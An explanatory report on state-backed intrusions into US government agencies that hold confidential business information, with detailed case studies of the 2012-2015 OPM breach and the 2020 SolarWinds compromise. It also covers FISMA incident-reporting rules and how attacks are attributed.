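# State-backed hacking of government agencies that hold company secrets

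## What agencies hold, and how a state breaks in

Governments hold a lot of information that belongs to companies. Companies submit some of it because the law requires them to, and some to get something in return, such as a licence. Civilian agencies, those outside the military and the intelligence services, hold much of it, and foreign states have been breaking into these agencies for more than a decade. A state-backed intrusion is unauthorized entry into a computer system by a government's own hackers or by people working for it. The best-known American case is the theft of personal data on millions of people from the Office of Personnel Management. The House Oversight Committee called the theft preventable in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016).

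AI developers now give governments confidential information about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Adversaries have already read many other government files, and they may be able to get this information from the agencies that receive it.

### Why companies hand over secrets

Regulators need information about a product to judge it, so a drug maker seeking approval describes its manufacturing process, and an exporter seeking a licence describes the goods and names the customer. Companies that submit safety tests also report what went wrong in them. The usual legal term for such material is confidential business information, meaning company information, including trade secrets, that the law protects from disclosure. Foreign buyers of US companies and the companies themselves send deal terms and descriptions of technology to CFIUS, the Treasury-chaired committee that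 reviews such purchases.

Banks give regulators more information than most companies do. Examiners read their loan books and internal risk reports, then write frank opinions about which banks are weak. These opinions and the data behind them are called supervisory information, and a bank may not publish even its own. Financial institutions must also file reports with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* that when hackers got into FinCEN in November 2026, the bureau extended the filing deadlines but did not disclose what the attackers might have seen.

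Agencies also share company information with each other. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal sharing of incident reports*, any federal agency that receives a company's report of a cyber incident must send it within 24 hours to CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian government networks. This is sensible because CISA can spot a campaign that no single regulator would see, but it also means a second agency holds the company's account of how hackers got in.

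Technology is the most obvious thing for a rival state to want. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), which surveys attacks that the US government has blamed on foreign actors, says that states steal intellectual property to strengthen their national companies. A regulator's file can be more useful than the company's own servers, because in it the company has already explained its product to an outsider.

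Other gains have little to do with technology. A government that knows which conditions a US reviewer plans to demand, and which the reviewer would drop, can coach its own firms before they negotiate. An intelligence service that learns its own agents are under investigation can warn them, or use them to mislead the FBI. Early in 2026, hackers reached an FBI system that held data from electronic surveillance and personal details of people under investigation, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026).

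Finally, an agency's files can help attackers break into the companies themselves. The files may describe a firm's network and its unrepaired weaknesses. They also name the employees who deal with the regulator, and attackers can imitate genuine email threads with officials to deceive those employees.

### From first entry to eviction

In 2017 ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, published a framework that divides an intrusion into stages: preparing, exploiting a flaw, securing lasting access, extending that access, and extracting data. Intruders go back and forth between these stages, but the sequence is a fair guide.

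*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, NSA and CNMF (a US military cyber force), gives the fullest recent account of how state-backed hackers look for a way in. QTFY is a Nanjing contractor, founded in 2018, that does business with units of China's Ministry of State Security. It built a scanning system named QScan, in which one server assigns tasks to rented machines, mostly outside China. These machines probe websites and devices and send the results to a second server. QScan has a library of more than 200 ready-made exploits, and it processed over two million tasks on a single day in 2024. At that volume, an agency with an unpatched device on the public internet is exposed even if nobody singled it out in advance.

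A companion product, QTRouter, passes the group's traffic through hijacked household devices and commercial proxy services, so a connection from China can look as if it comes from an ordinary local user. The favourite targets are machines that must be reachable from the internet, such as the gateways staff use to log in from home. Prompt patching fixes many of the flaws in these machines, but not all. In September 2024 the group used zero-day exploits, which attack flaws before a fix exists, against an Ivanti appliance at three Department of Energy laboratories.

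Intruders can also get in through a supplier's software, service or credentials, which is called a supply-chain compromise. The FBI told Congress that the hackers in its 2026 breach had exploited a commercial internet provider's vendor infrastructure, according to Politico reporting cited by Fox News (2026).

**Stolen credentials.** Once on a machine, an intruder collects passwords, login tokens and digital keys, then uses them to log in to other systems. In the logs, this looks like an employee at work. Service accounts, which are for software rather than people, are especially useful because they often have wide privileges and there is no human user to notice an unusual login.

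**Wider privileges.** An ordinary user's account gives access only to that user's files, so the intruder looks for a software flaw or an administrator's credentials left on the machine. An administrator can read other people's files, create new accounts and sometimes switch off logging. The intruder may also set up other ways in at this stage, so that fixing the original flaw doesn't shut them out.

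**Movement between machines.** The first computer an intruder breaks into rarely holds the information they want, so they move from one computer to the next. They often use the same remote-management tools as the agency's own technicians, which makes their traffic hard to tell from routine maintenance.

**Search and exfiltration.** The intruders next list folders, search mailboxes for keywords, and decide what is worth taking. They then copy the data out, a step called exfiltration. They commonly compress and encrypt the files first and send them to an unremarkable-looking server. In a May 2024 campaign, QTFY used a flaw in a Check Point gateway to take data from more than 300 organizations around the world.

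**Discovery.** The time between an intruder's entry and discovery is called the dwell time. How much investigators can reconstruct afterwards depends heavily on logs. In a May 2026 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for twelve, including on systems that contractors run for them, according to PubKGroup, a publisher of procurement news. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that agencies have up to 320 days to reach the memorandum's third maturity level, which puts the deadline in spring 2027. Even at an agency that meets the standard, the record of the entry may be gone if the intruder has been inside for eighteen months.

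**Eviction.** Defenders have to close every route at about the same time. If they miss one, the intruder comes back knowing what they look for. Eviction also can't recover data the intruder has already copied. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced that it had learned on February 11, 2025 of odd interactions between an administrative account and staff mailboxes (OCC, 2025). On February 12 it confirmed that the activity was unauthorized and disabled the compromised accounts.

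### Why the mailbox matters as much as the database

An agency can guard a database well by restricting who may query it and recording every query, but these protections don't cover the copies staff make to do their work. For example, an examiner might download a bank's figures into a spreadsheet, attach it to a draft memo and email it to three colleagues, one of whom replies to everyone with a corrected version. There would then be copies in four mailboxes and probably in several download folders.

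In the OCC case, the material at risk was in the emails and attachments of executives and employees. It included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that the agency uses in its examinations. The OCC's announcement didn't mention a break-in to an examination database, and an intruder with access to those mailboxes would have had little need for one. Email also contains staff arguments about what the figures mean and what the agency should do next, which most databases lack.

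### Unclassified and classified systems

Information is classified when the government formally judges that its disclosure would damage national security. Officials need a clearance to read it, and they read it on separate networks cut off from the ordinary internet. Company secrets are normally unclassified, because the companies that write them have to be able to send them in and few of their staff have clearances. Trade secret laws limit what officials may disclose but do not require agencies to store the files on a separate network, so agencies keep them on the same kind of system as their everyday email.

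The label "unclassified" is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a theft would do. The FBI confirmed in a statement that its system with the surveillance data was on an unclassified network, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026).

Separating classified networks from unclassified ones makes software flaws much harder to reach, but the same flaws can exist on both. After hackers breached an unclassified system of the CIA and ODNI in November 2026, a person familiar with the matter said that classified systems were unaffected, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*. This was a very early account from one unnamed person. Classified networks also run common software. That same month, an outage hit a classified NSA communications network, and the Director of National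 Intelligence linked it to the patching of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, as DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*. The outage is not evidence of an intrusion, but it illustrates the overlap in software. Separation also has a practical drawback, because a regulator that moved company files onto a classified network would lock out its own uncleared staff and the engineers who could answer their questions.

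### What FISMA requires

The main US law on the security of federal systems is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, or FISMA. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* requires the head of each agency to provide protection in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. This duty extends to systems that contractors run for the agency. Agencies must test their controls at least once a year, keep a process for fixing any weaknesses found, and report annually to Congress.

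The law left the definition of a "major incident" to the White House budget office. The current definition comes from *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025), which the office's then director issued in January 2025. It covers an incident "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to US national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Agencies must also make a major-incident determination when someone gains unauthorized access to the personal data of 100,000 or more people. The White House list of budget office memoranda showed no newer FISMA guidance as of early July 2026.

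An agency must report a major incident to CISA and the Office of Management and Budget within one hour of deciding that it is major. It must notify Congress and its own inspector general within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident has occurred. If the incident involves personal data, the agency must send Congress a further report within 30 days of discovery.

The seven-day limit starts when an agency judges an incident to be major, not at the first alarm. The OCC confirmed its intrusion on February 12, 2025 and notified Congress of a major incident on April 8, 55 days later. The FBI opened its inquiry on February 17, 2026 and, according to CPO Magazine, decided on March 23 that the incident was major. Neither interval necessarily broke the rule, since working out what an intruder read takes time. Other delays may be harder to defend. The Government Accountability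 Office, which audits agencies for Congress, was expected to flag that the Department of Homeland Security had reported several 2026 incidents late, according to a source cited in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The rules leave a larger gap for companies. The only numerical threshold for a major incident is the number of people whose personal data was compromised. If a spy copied one firm's most valuable design and nobody's personal data, the incident would be major only if the agency judged that it would do demonstrable harm of the listed kinds. The statute requires agencies to notify inspectors general and committees of Congress, among others, but not the firm whose secrets were taken. Other laws or agreements may fill that gap in particular cases.

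### Who did it

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an intrusion. Investigators start with the techniques and malicious software used, then trace the servers that controlled the software and ask who would want the victim's data. The Congressional Research Service describes three levels of confidence. High confidence means the conclusion is beyond reasonable doubt, with no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but still leaves room for another culprit, and low confidence means the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps.

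Readers seldom see that working, so it helps to sort attributions by who stands behind them.

*Official attribution* is a claim that a government makes publicly in its own name. The Congressional Research Service ranks a court's finding of guilt highest, then an indictment, then an official statement. The evidence can include secret intelligence, but there is usually a public document to examine. In March 2025, for instance, the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two Ministry of Public Security officers, over hacking by contractors at the direction of Chinese ministries.

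Official accounts do not always make clear whether an attack succeeded. In their August 2026 account of QTFY, the FBI, NSA and CNMF wrote that the group had "used" an exploit against the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and NASA in 2019. They did not say whether it worked, although they marked other attempts as unsuccessful. Press coverage described the attacks as breaches, as in Kelly (2026), *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA*. Officials then retreated, and iTnews' *US officials backpedal on claims that gov agencies were hacked* summarized their new position as "Targets, not victims."

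*Reported attribution* rests on unnamed officials who speak to journalists. The officials may well be right, and may have seen the intelligence, but outsiders can't check. Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quotes a December 2026 New York Times report that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for intrusions into networks that the CIA and FBI use. The suspected Chinese link in the FBI surveillance breach is also a reported attribution. It came from press reports, while the FBI said in its own statement only that the intruders had entered through a third party.

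Security firms are hard to place in this scheme because they often publish more technical evidence than governments do but usually lack classified intelligence. They also tend to name a cluster of activity rather than a country. A firm's findings can strengthen an attribution but don't make it official.

*Absent attribution* means that nobody in a position to know has publicly named a culprit. When the Department of Agriculture took systems offline in November 2026, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* that it was unclear who had got in or whether they had taken any data. The OCC's announcement named no one either. Investigators in such cases may not know who was responsible, or may know and prefer not to say. Asking which country would have wanted the files is a reasonable way to form a suspicion, but without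 technical evidence the suspicion remains conjecture, which the Congressional Research Service puts at the bottom of its ranking.

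## The Office of Personnel Management, 2012 to 2015

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the human resources department of the US civil service. It keeps federal workers' employment records, and at the time of the breach it also ran background investigations for most agencies. Applicants for a security clearance fill in the SF-86, a 127-page form according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The resulting files can cover a person's mental health treatment, drug use and gambling debts, and name relatives and friends.

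The OPM breach exposed records about people. The agency doesn't license products or examine companies, so the breach is evidence of how well a civilian agency defended its network, not of the theft of industrial secrets. The evidence is unusually detailed because the House Oversight Committee investigated for a year, interviewed the engineers involved and subpoenaed OPM's documents.

### One intruder watched, another missed

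Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) dates the first traces of the attackers to July 2012, drawing on a 241-page report by the Republican majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. OPM noticed nothing for 20 months. It kept so few logs that, a committee staffer told Nextgov, nobody will probably ever know what the attackers touched during about 17 of those months. When Katherine Archuleta, then OPM's director, testified in June 2015, she could trace the intruder's activity back only to November 2013, according to the committee's printed hearing, *OPM Data Breach* (2017).

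On March 20, 2014, US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's emergency response team, told OPM that data was leaving its network. A case study by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence says an unnamed third party made the original report.

OPM and US-CERT decided to watch the intruder, whom the majority staff called Hacker X1, before acting. They had a reasonable case for this, because watching could reveal what the intruder wanted and which routes the defenders would have to close. But they watched for 68 days, and by the end X1 had taken manuals describing OPM's servers. Donna Seymour, the agency's chief information officer, told the committee that some of the stolen documents were outdated, but conceded that a reader could learn about OPM's platform and infrastructure from them.

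On May 7, while the defenders were watching X1, another hacker, X2, logged in with OPM credentials assigned to an employee of KeyPoint, a company that carried out background investigations for the agency (Krebs on Security, 2016). In the logs, this looked like a contractor starting work. X2 then installed PlugX, according to The Register (2016). This malware gave X2 a backdoor, a way in that didn't depend on the original login.

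Later that month OPM saw X1 load keyloggers, which record everything a person types, onto the workstations of several database administrators. X1 was also getting close to the background investigation files. On May 27 OPM shut down servers and cleaned infected machines to evict X1, an operation it called the "Big Bang". US-CERT's director, Ann Barron-DiCamillo, testified that the response team concluded the next day that the intruder was gone. The team was right about X1, but X2 had been inside for 20 days, and the eviction did not remove the backdoor.

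The Cipher Brief reports that X2 began copying background investigation files on July 3. The copying continued into August. On July 21, Archuleta told a television interviewer that OPM had not had a security breach and had lost no information. A year later she told the committee that she had meant personal information. Nobody at OPM knew about X2 at the time, but her statement was wrong even about X1, who had taken the manuals.

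In October, X2 moved into the Department of the Interior data center that held OPM's personnel records. The attackers controlled their malware through web addresses they had registered, including one that looked like an OPM training site and another that looked like a Washington newspaper.

| What the attackers took | When | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals and system documents | By May 2014 | Not applicable |
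| Background investigation files | July 3 to August 2014 | 21.5 million |
| Personnel records | December 15, 2014 | 4.2 million |
| Fingerprints | March 26, 2015 | 5.6 million |

The background files covered 21.5 million people, including 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, according to Computer Weekly's *Basic security could have prevented OPM breach, says report*. The fingerprints belonged to people already in that group. Adding the personnel records gives 25.7 million, the upper figure in Kennel's *OPM vs. APT*, but some people were probably in both sets of files, so the true total is likely lower.

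OPM found the first sign of X2 on April 15, 2015, 343 days after X2 entered its network. The first background files had been stolen more than nine months before that discovery.

### Who found X2

For a while, two accounts of the discovery circulated. In June 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that CyTech, a small security company, had found the breach while demonstrating its product at OPM on April 21. The leaders of the House Intelligence Committee passed CyTech's account to the Oversight Committee but warned that their staff had not verified it.

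Documents that Elijah Cummings, the Oversight Committee's senior Democrat, set out in a May 2016 letter suggest otherwise. According to the letter, OPM's security staff noticed an unfamiliar encryption certificate on April 15. That day or the next, a contract engineer named Brendan Saulsbury found malware on two servers that was connecting to a machine the attackers controlled. The malicious file posed as part of McAfee's antivirus software. Saulsbury told investigators that he was sure the file was malicious because OPM didn't use McAfee. He was using a tool made by another security company, Cylance, and on April 17 OPM's head of IT security emailed Seymour that Cylance's staff were coming in because their tool had found the malware.

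CyTech's chief executive also described finding files disguised as McAfee's, so his product did work, but it wasn't the first to detect the breach. The Republican chairman, Jason Chaffetz, declined to sign Cummings's letter, but his staff's timeline also shows OPM finding the first indicator of the breach on April 15.

The majority's other complaints about OPM's treatment of CyTech are better founded. The House Oversight Committee asked government auditors whether OPM had broken the law by keeping and using the company's software without paying. OPM also returned CyTech's device with all its data wiped. The majority staff linked this to an order to preserve evidence, but according to the committee's own report, the order came on August 21, 2015, a day after OPM returned the device. Still, the committee had been asking OPM for documents about CyTech since July, and a careful agency would have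 kept a copy of the data.

Finding X2 at OPM led investigators to the intrusion at Interior. The Department of Homeland Security screens civilian agencies' internet traffic with a system called EINSTEIN, which compares the traffic with signatures of known threats. EINSTEIN had no signature for X2's malware until OPM found the malware and US-CERT wrote one. The system then detected the intruder in the Interior data center. In the record of the first hearing, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *OPM* (2016), Chaffetz called EINSTEIN "completely useless" in this case, while Andy Ozment, Homeland Security's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, credited it with a key role. Chaffetz was right about the detection at OPM and Ozment about the one at Interior, because a system that relies on signatures can't detect a new tool until someone else has found it, but can then help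 other victims detect it sooner.

Working out the losses took much longer. OPM announced the theft of 4.2 million personnel records on June 4 but did not give the figure of 21.5 million until July 9. Ozment told Federal News Network that the forensic work on OPM's own network was harder.

### What OPM had left undone

The budget office had told agencies to require smart cards for logging in to all their systems by October 2011, the start of fiscal year 2012. With a card requirement, a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. OPM fell far short of this. Nextgov reported from the majority's findings that 99 percent of users needed only a password to get onto the network. OPM's assistant inspector general for audits, Esser (2015), reported in *OPM*, his written statement to the first hearing, that more than 95 percent of workstations required a card by the end of September 2014, but none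 of the agency's 47 major applications did. Both figures may be right, since Esser was counting workstations and his figure is probably the later one. Requiring a card at office workstations also doesn't stop an intruder who connects from elsewhere, and Dark Reading reported that the KeyPoint credentials were for OPM's remote-access service.

OPM was also running systems without current security assessments. Federal rules require an agency to assess a system's security and formally authorize it before use. In 2014, 21 OPM systems were due for this, and 11 missed it. Two of the 11 hosted over 65 percent of the systems that OPM operated itself, and two others belonged to the office that ran background investigations. In November 2014, the inspector general suggested that Archuleta consider shutting the 11 down. She refused because retirees would have gone unpaid and new clearances would have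 stopped. She also pointed out that the intruders were already inside by then.

Her reasons were fair. A lapsed authorization isn't a security flaw, and investigators traced X2's entry to a stolen credential. But the lapses made it more likely that any flaws would go unnoticed. In April 2015 Seymour's office extended the old authorizations by memorandum, which budget office rules didn't allow. An audit later that year by the OPM Office of the Inspector General found that up to 23 systems lacked a valid authorization.

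Network segmentation, which means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest, was weak too. X2 started with one contractor's login, reached the background files, and then got into the Interior Department's data center. The department's chief information officer, Sylvia Burns, told the committee that the intruder had access to the data center's overall environment, though investigators had found no sign of theft from anyone except OPM. Chaffetz asked why OPM kept the files of people no longer under investigation on a live network. Taking those files offline would have made the theft smaller despite OPM's other mistakes, and it would have needed no new security technology.

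The gaps in logging did the most damage to the investigation. OPM began recording traffic in and out of its main background investigation system only in March 2014. Even after that, the tool that was supposed to combine logs and spot suspicious patterns received data from only 80 percent of major systems, Esser found. Some regular scans for software flaws weren't working properly, and some servers weren't scanned at all. OPM also didn't have a complete list of its servers and databases, so it couldn't be sure which ones it had failed to monitor.

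The angriest exchange of the first hearing was about encryption. Chaffetz asked several times why OPM had not encrypted Social Security numbers. Archuleta answered that some networks were too old for it, and that an intruder with the right credentials can often decrypt the data anyway. The inspector general, McFarland (2015), rejected the first answer in *OPM Data Breach*, because some of the breached systems ran on modern software that could have supported encryption. The second answer is harder to dismiss. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but the system still decrypts it for authorized accounts, and X2 had stolen privileged ones. McFarland also suggested data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information leaving the network. That might have helped more, since it doesn't depend on who is logged in.

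Low spending was part of the problem. OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity in fiscal 2015, the least of the 24 agencies listed in the budget office's figures. The Intercept (2016) made this comparison its headline. Archuleta testified that OPM had put nearly $70 million into new security controls over fiscal 2014 and 2015, so the two totals must cover different things. Most of the new money came after the March 2014 alarm.

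OPM already knew about these weaknesses. Its inspector general's warnings went back to 2005, according to CyberScoop's *‘Failure of OPM’s leadership’ led to historic data breaches*. The fiscal 2007 audit reported a "material weakness", the auditors' term for a severe deficiency, because OPM lacked security policies. In 2009 the auditors added that no one was in charge of security across the agency. Each office ran its own systems, often through staff who had no security background and also held another full-time job. The auditors kept the finding every year through 2013, then downgraded it in 2014 because OPM had started to centralize security.

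Before Seymour joined, her office had objected to the 2012 finding, partly on the grounds that OPM had lost no sensitive data that year. The auditors replied that there had been numerous incidents. Neither side knew that attackers had entered the network in July, before the fiscal year ended.

### Would basic controls have stopped it?

The committee's summary called the breach preventable, but the full report was more cautious. The staff wrote that basic controls and a faster rollout of better tools could have "significantly delayed, potentially prevented or significantly mitigated the theft", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Lessons from the OPM breach* (2016). They claimed only that smart cards by themselves could have delayed or mitigated it.

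A second login factor would probably have blocked X2's entry on May 7, 2014, because X2 used a stolen credential. Barron-DiCamillo testified that two-factor login cut off the intruder's continued access once OPM introduced it. The majority staff dated that change for remote logins to early 2015, but X2 was still stealing fingerprints on March 26, and the malware was still making outbound connections in mid-April. Either OPM finished the change later than "early 2015" suggests, or the backdoor kept working for a while without the login. If the backdoor kept working, adding smart cards after May 7 would have helped less than the majority staff implied.

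The majority's argument also depends on how much time OPM had after learning that hackers were after its sensitive data. If it learned this from the March 20 alert, it had 48 days before X2 logged in. That isn't long for an agency that couldn't list its own servers, but covering remote logins is a much smaller job than converting 47 applications. Counting from the budget office's deadline instead, OPM had more than two and a half years.

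The evidence for better detection tools is stronger, because OPM used Cylance's software in April 2015 and found the malware. If OPM had used it across the network right after the Big Bang, it would have had about five weeks to catch X2 before X2 stole the first background files. The software might still have failed, since the attackers may have used different malware in 2014, but this is the most plausible way OPM could have avoided the whole theft.

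Investigators never established exactly how the first intruder got in, so nobody can say whether smart cards would have prevented that break-in in 2012. Kennel, a security practitioner who compared the attack with standard lists of controls, concluded that two-factor login and proper log analysis would have made it more difficult. That seems about right. The attackers were patient and interested in several organizations at once, and they would probably have looked for another way in. OPM could very likely have limited the theft and might have prevented it.

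### The contractors' share

OPM had outsourced much of its vetting to private companies. According to The CyberWire, it hired USIS in 1996 to save money, then added KeyPoint and CACI in 2009. Hackers got into both USIS and KeyPoint.

USIS detected an attack on its systems in June 2014. The company announced in August that the intruders had compromised the records of at least 25,000 government workers. OPM had approved the company's security plans that year and had visited in May. The Associated Press' *Files of more than 40,000 federal workers breached* (2014) reported that the two sides then argued over how far USIS needed to upgrade its defenses. OPM stopped the company's work in August and later ended the contract, and USIS went bankrupt.

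KeyPoint then let in US-CERT, at Seymour's request. A first team from Homeland Security found no malware. In September a second team found two computers infected with malware that commercial antivirus software couldn't detect. OPM decided to notify more than 48,000 workers that their information might be at risk. KeyPoint's chief executive, Eric Hess, testified that the malware had not worked properly and that neither investigation had found evidence of stolen personal data. But Cummings said at the same hearing that KeyPoint had apparently lacked the logs to show how much data had been taken, so the lack of evidence was not very reassuring.

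How X2 got the KeyPoint employee's credentials is still unclear. According to the CyberWire, the attackers broke into the contractors first and found the credentials there. Hess denied any link between the two breaches and said the employee had been working on an OPM system, not a KeyPoint one. Krebs on Security dates the malware on KeyPoint's web server to June 5, 2014, four weeks after X2 had used the credentials. An earlier break-in at KeyPoint could have gone unrecorded, but there is no public evidence of one.

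The committee's Democrats focused on contractors in their reply, a 21-page memo released on the same day as the majority report. Their main finding was that the government's security requirements for contractors were inadequate, and they accused the majority of neglecting this issue (House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM*, 2016). They also said that nobody in the intelligence community or elsewhere had detected the attackers, and that only tools OPM had deployed under Seymour had caught them, a claim the documents support.

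The Democrats were also right about the contract requirements. USIS had passed OPM's annual review just before it found hackers on its network, so either the standard was too low or OPM was checking it badly. But this doesn't excuse OPM's own login security. However X2 got the credentials, they were enough to get in only because OPM required nothing more. The two parties' accounts are compatible, although the parties presented them as rivals. The Democrats' account explains why outsiders had credentials for the network, and the majority's explains why one stolen set gave access to so much of it.

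### Blame and attribution

The majority staff called the breach a "failure of culture and leadership, not technology". Archuleta resigned in July 2015. Seymour resigned in February 2016, after Chaffetz had demanded it at least five times by Cummings's count. Archuleta's successor, Cobert, disagreed with much of the majority's report and wrote that it did not fully reflect where the agency stood by then (*Report on Cyber Intrusions at OPM*, 2016). OPM had made progress, but eleven months later the GAO's *Information Security* (2017) found that it had completed only 11 of the 19 improvements US-CERT had recommended.

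Barron-DiCamillo's testimony makes it harder to treat OPM as an exception. She told the committee that OPM's networks in May 2014 were "not unlike" those of similar agencies, strong in some areas and weak in others. She had a reason to be diplomatic, since US-CERT depends on agencies asking it for help. But her team had seen many government networks from the inside, unlike most of OPM's critics.

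The majority staff concluded that a group called Axiom was likely behind the intrusion found in March 2014, and that another, Deep Panda, was likely behind the one found in April 2015. According to Federal News Network, they based this on the malware and on methods that resembled those used in earlier hacks linked to the same groups. They also thought the two intrusions were probably connected. Security companies tie both groups to China, but Chaffetz would say only that the attack came from overseas.

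The Obama administration was just as reticent. Security Affairs quoted Michael Daniel, a White House official, as saying in 2015 that "not doing public attribution" didn't mean the government was doing nothing. In February 2020, Attorney General William Barr officially listed the OPM theft among China's thefts of Americans' personal data while announcing charges in a different case, the theft of records from the credit bureau Equifax. His attribution of the OPM theft was only an official statement, so nobody has had to prove it in court.

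### What the files were good for

The clearest known effect was on the CIA. In June 2015 PBS carried officials' statements that the stolen data covered military and intelligence personnel, but CIA officers were at risk because they were mostly missing from OPM's files. The CIA ran its own background checks, and some of its officers worked abroad under cover as State Department employees. A government with the stolen files could compare them with the list of American diplomats in its capital and look for names that had no file. Krebs on Security, citing the Washington Post, reported that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the Beijing embassy for this reason.

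The withdrawal was a precaution and doesn't prove that anyone made the comparison. There is little public evidence of what the thieves did with the data. *Office of Personnel Management data breach (2015)*, a casebook entry from the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center, lists the purpose of the attack as unclear. Espionage is the obvious explanation, because the files record the debts, habits and foreign contacts that an intelligence recruiter would want to know about. The files will stay useful for decades because fingerprints and personal histories, unlike passwords, can't be replaced.

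Krebs on Security also cited a source in the intelligence community who had asked whether intruders who could copy clearance files unnoticed for so long might have changed some too, for example to grant a clearance to one of their recruits. This possibility got much less attention than the theft, and no evidence has emerged that it happened. OPM had no logs for most of the first 20 months, so it would have had trouble ruling it out.

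## Reforms after 2015, and the supplier attacks of 2020 and 2023

In June 2015, after the OPM theft, the White House budget office began a 30-day "cyber sprint" to fix the same weaknesses at every civilian agency. It told agencies to patch critical flaws immediately, cut the number of people with administrator privileges, and make staff log in with a smart card or an equally strong method. Agencies also had to identify their "high-value assets", according to the White House's *Modernizing Federal Cybersecurity* (2015).

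Tony Scott, then the government's chief information officer, reported the results of the cyber sprint in the White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century*. The share of civilian users with strong login rose from 42 to 72 percent, and among privileged users it rose from 33 to nearly 75 percent. Defense Daily's *OMB Releases Cyber Sprint Results* reported that 14 of 24 agencies met the budget office's target of 75 percent of all users.

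Such big gains in one month suggest that much of the delay since the 2011 deadline came from low priority rather than technical difficulty, because no agency can rebuild its systems in 30 days. But the figures count users, and OPM's bigger gap had been in its applications. Scott called the sprint "only one leg of a marathon" and blamed decades of underfunding for the state of federal networks.

In December 2015 Congress also required civilian agencies to use EINSTEIN, Homeland Security's traffic-screening system. A second monitoring program, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), uses tools inside agency networks to list devices and their known flaws. Such a list was one of the basic things OPM had lacked. Each agency sees the results on a dashboard, which feeds a government-wide one at CISA. According to a U.S. House hearing record, CISA pays for the tools for two years and the agency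 pays after that.

The government also took background investigations away from OPM. In 2016 the Obama administration put them in a new bureau inside OPM and had the Defense Department build the bureau's computer systems. In 2019 President Trump ordered the whole operation moved to the Defense Department, whose Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency took it over that October. The Defense Department had more money and expertise for security, but it also inherited OPM's old systems. Few regulators could copy this solution, because their staff need companies' files every day.

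### A signed update

The 2015 reforms dealt mainly with intruders who exploit unpatched flaws or log in with someone else's password. In 2020, Russian intelligence got into agencies through software that the agencies had bought and installed.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, software that administrators use to monitor all the machines on a network. Orion needs broad access to do this, so administrators commonly give it highly privileged accounts, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector Organizations*. The intruders got into SolarWinds' software production process and put a malicious version of one file into Orion.

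SolarWinds then signed the file and sent it out in an update. A signature is a code, made with a secret key, that lets a customer's computer confirm that a file came from the company and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The intruders had added their code before the file was signed, so the signature was genuine and the check passed. Agencies that followed good practice and installed updates promptly got the malicious code sooner.

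Wales (2021), then CISA's acting director, told the Senate in *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* that nearly 18,000 organizations had received the compromised Orion update. Once installed, the update contacted a web address unique to each victim, in traffic made to look like Orion's own. The intruders left most of these organizations alone, but they could use the reply to direct machines that interested them to a second server and control them from there.

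On the networks they chose, the intruders used their access to attack the victim's own login system. Employees prove their identity to this system before reading cloud email, and it issues them a token, a digital pass that it has signed. Microsoft's cloud accepts the token without asking for the password or smart card again. The intruders took control of the certificate that signs the tokens, so they could make a valid token for any employee. Requiring a smart card doesn't stop this, because someone who can forge a token never has to log in.

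The intruders also added their own credentials to service accounts in Microsoft's cloud, which let them copy email while leaving little trace. CISA noted in January 2021 that Microsoft logged this kind of mailbox access only at some licence levels. The same gap hampered the Commerce Department's investigation in 2023.

Orion was the best-known way in, but the intruders also used others. CISA found victims whose Orion software showed no sign of exploitation, and it traced some entries to guessed passwords and badly protected administrator credentials. Wales testified that some of the related email break-ins happened before SolarWinds distributed the backdoor, and he dated the campaign to at least September 2019. The same intruders were therefore still exploiting the kind of weak logins that the sprint had targeted, although the victims in those cases may have been companies rather than agencies.

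### Nine agencies

Wales counted nine compromised federal agencies. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, put the number of compromised companies at about 100, according to *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021). The government had not yet released the full list of agencies, but several had confirmed the intrusions.

The Treasury's breach looked serious, according to Senator Ron Wyden, whose committee staff the department had briefed. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Statement Following Treasury and IRS Briefing on SolarWinds Hack* dates the start of the breach to July 2020, about five months before its discovery. The intruders got into dozens of email accounts and into systems of the Departmental Offices, where the Treasury's most senior officials work. The Treasury learned about the email accounts from Microsoft and did not yet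 know exactly what the intruders had taken. The IRS, which is part of the Treasury, said it had no evidence of a compromise.

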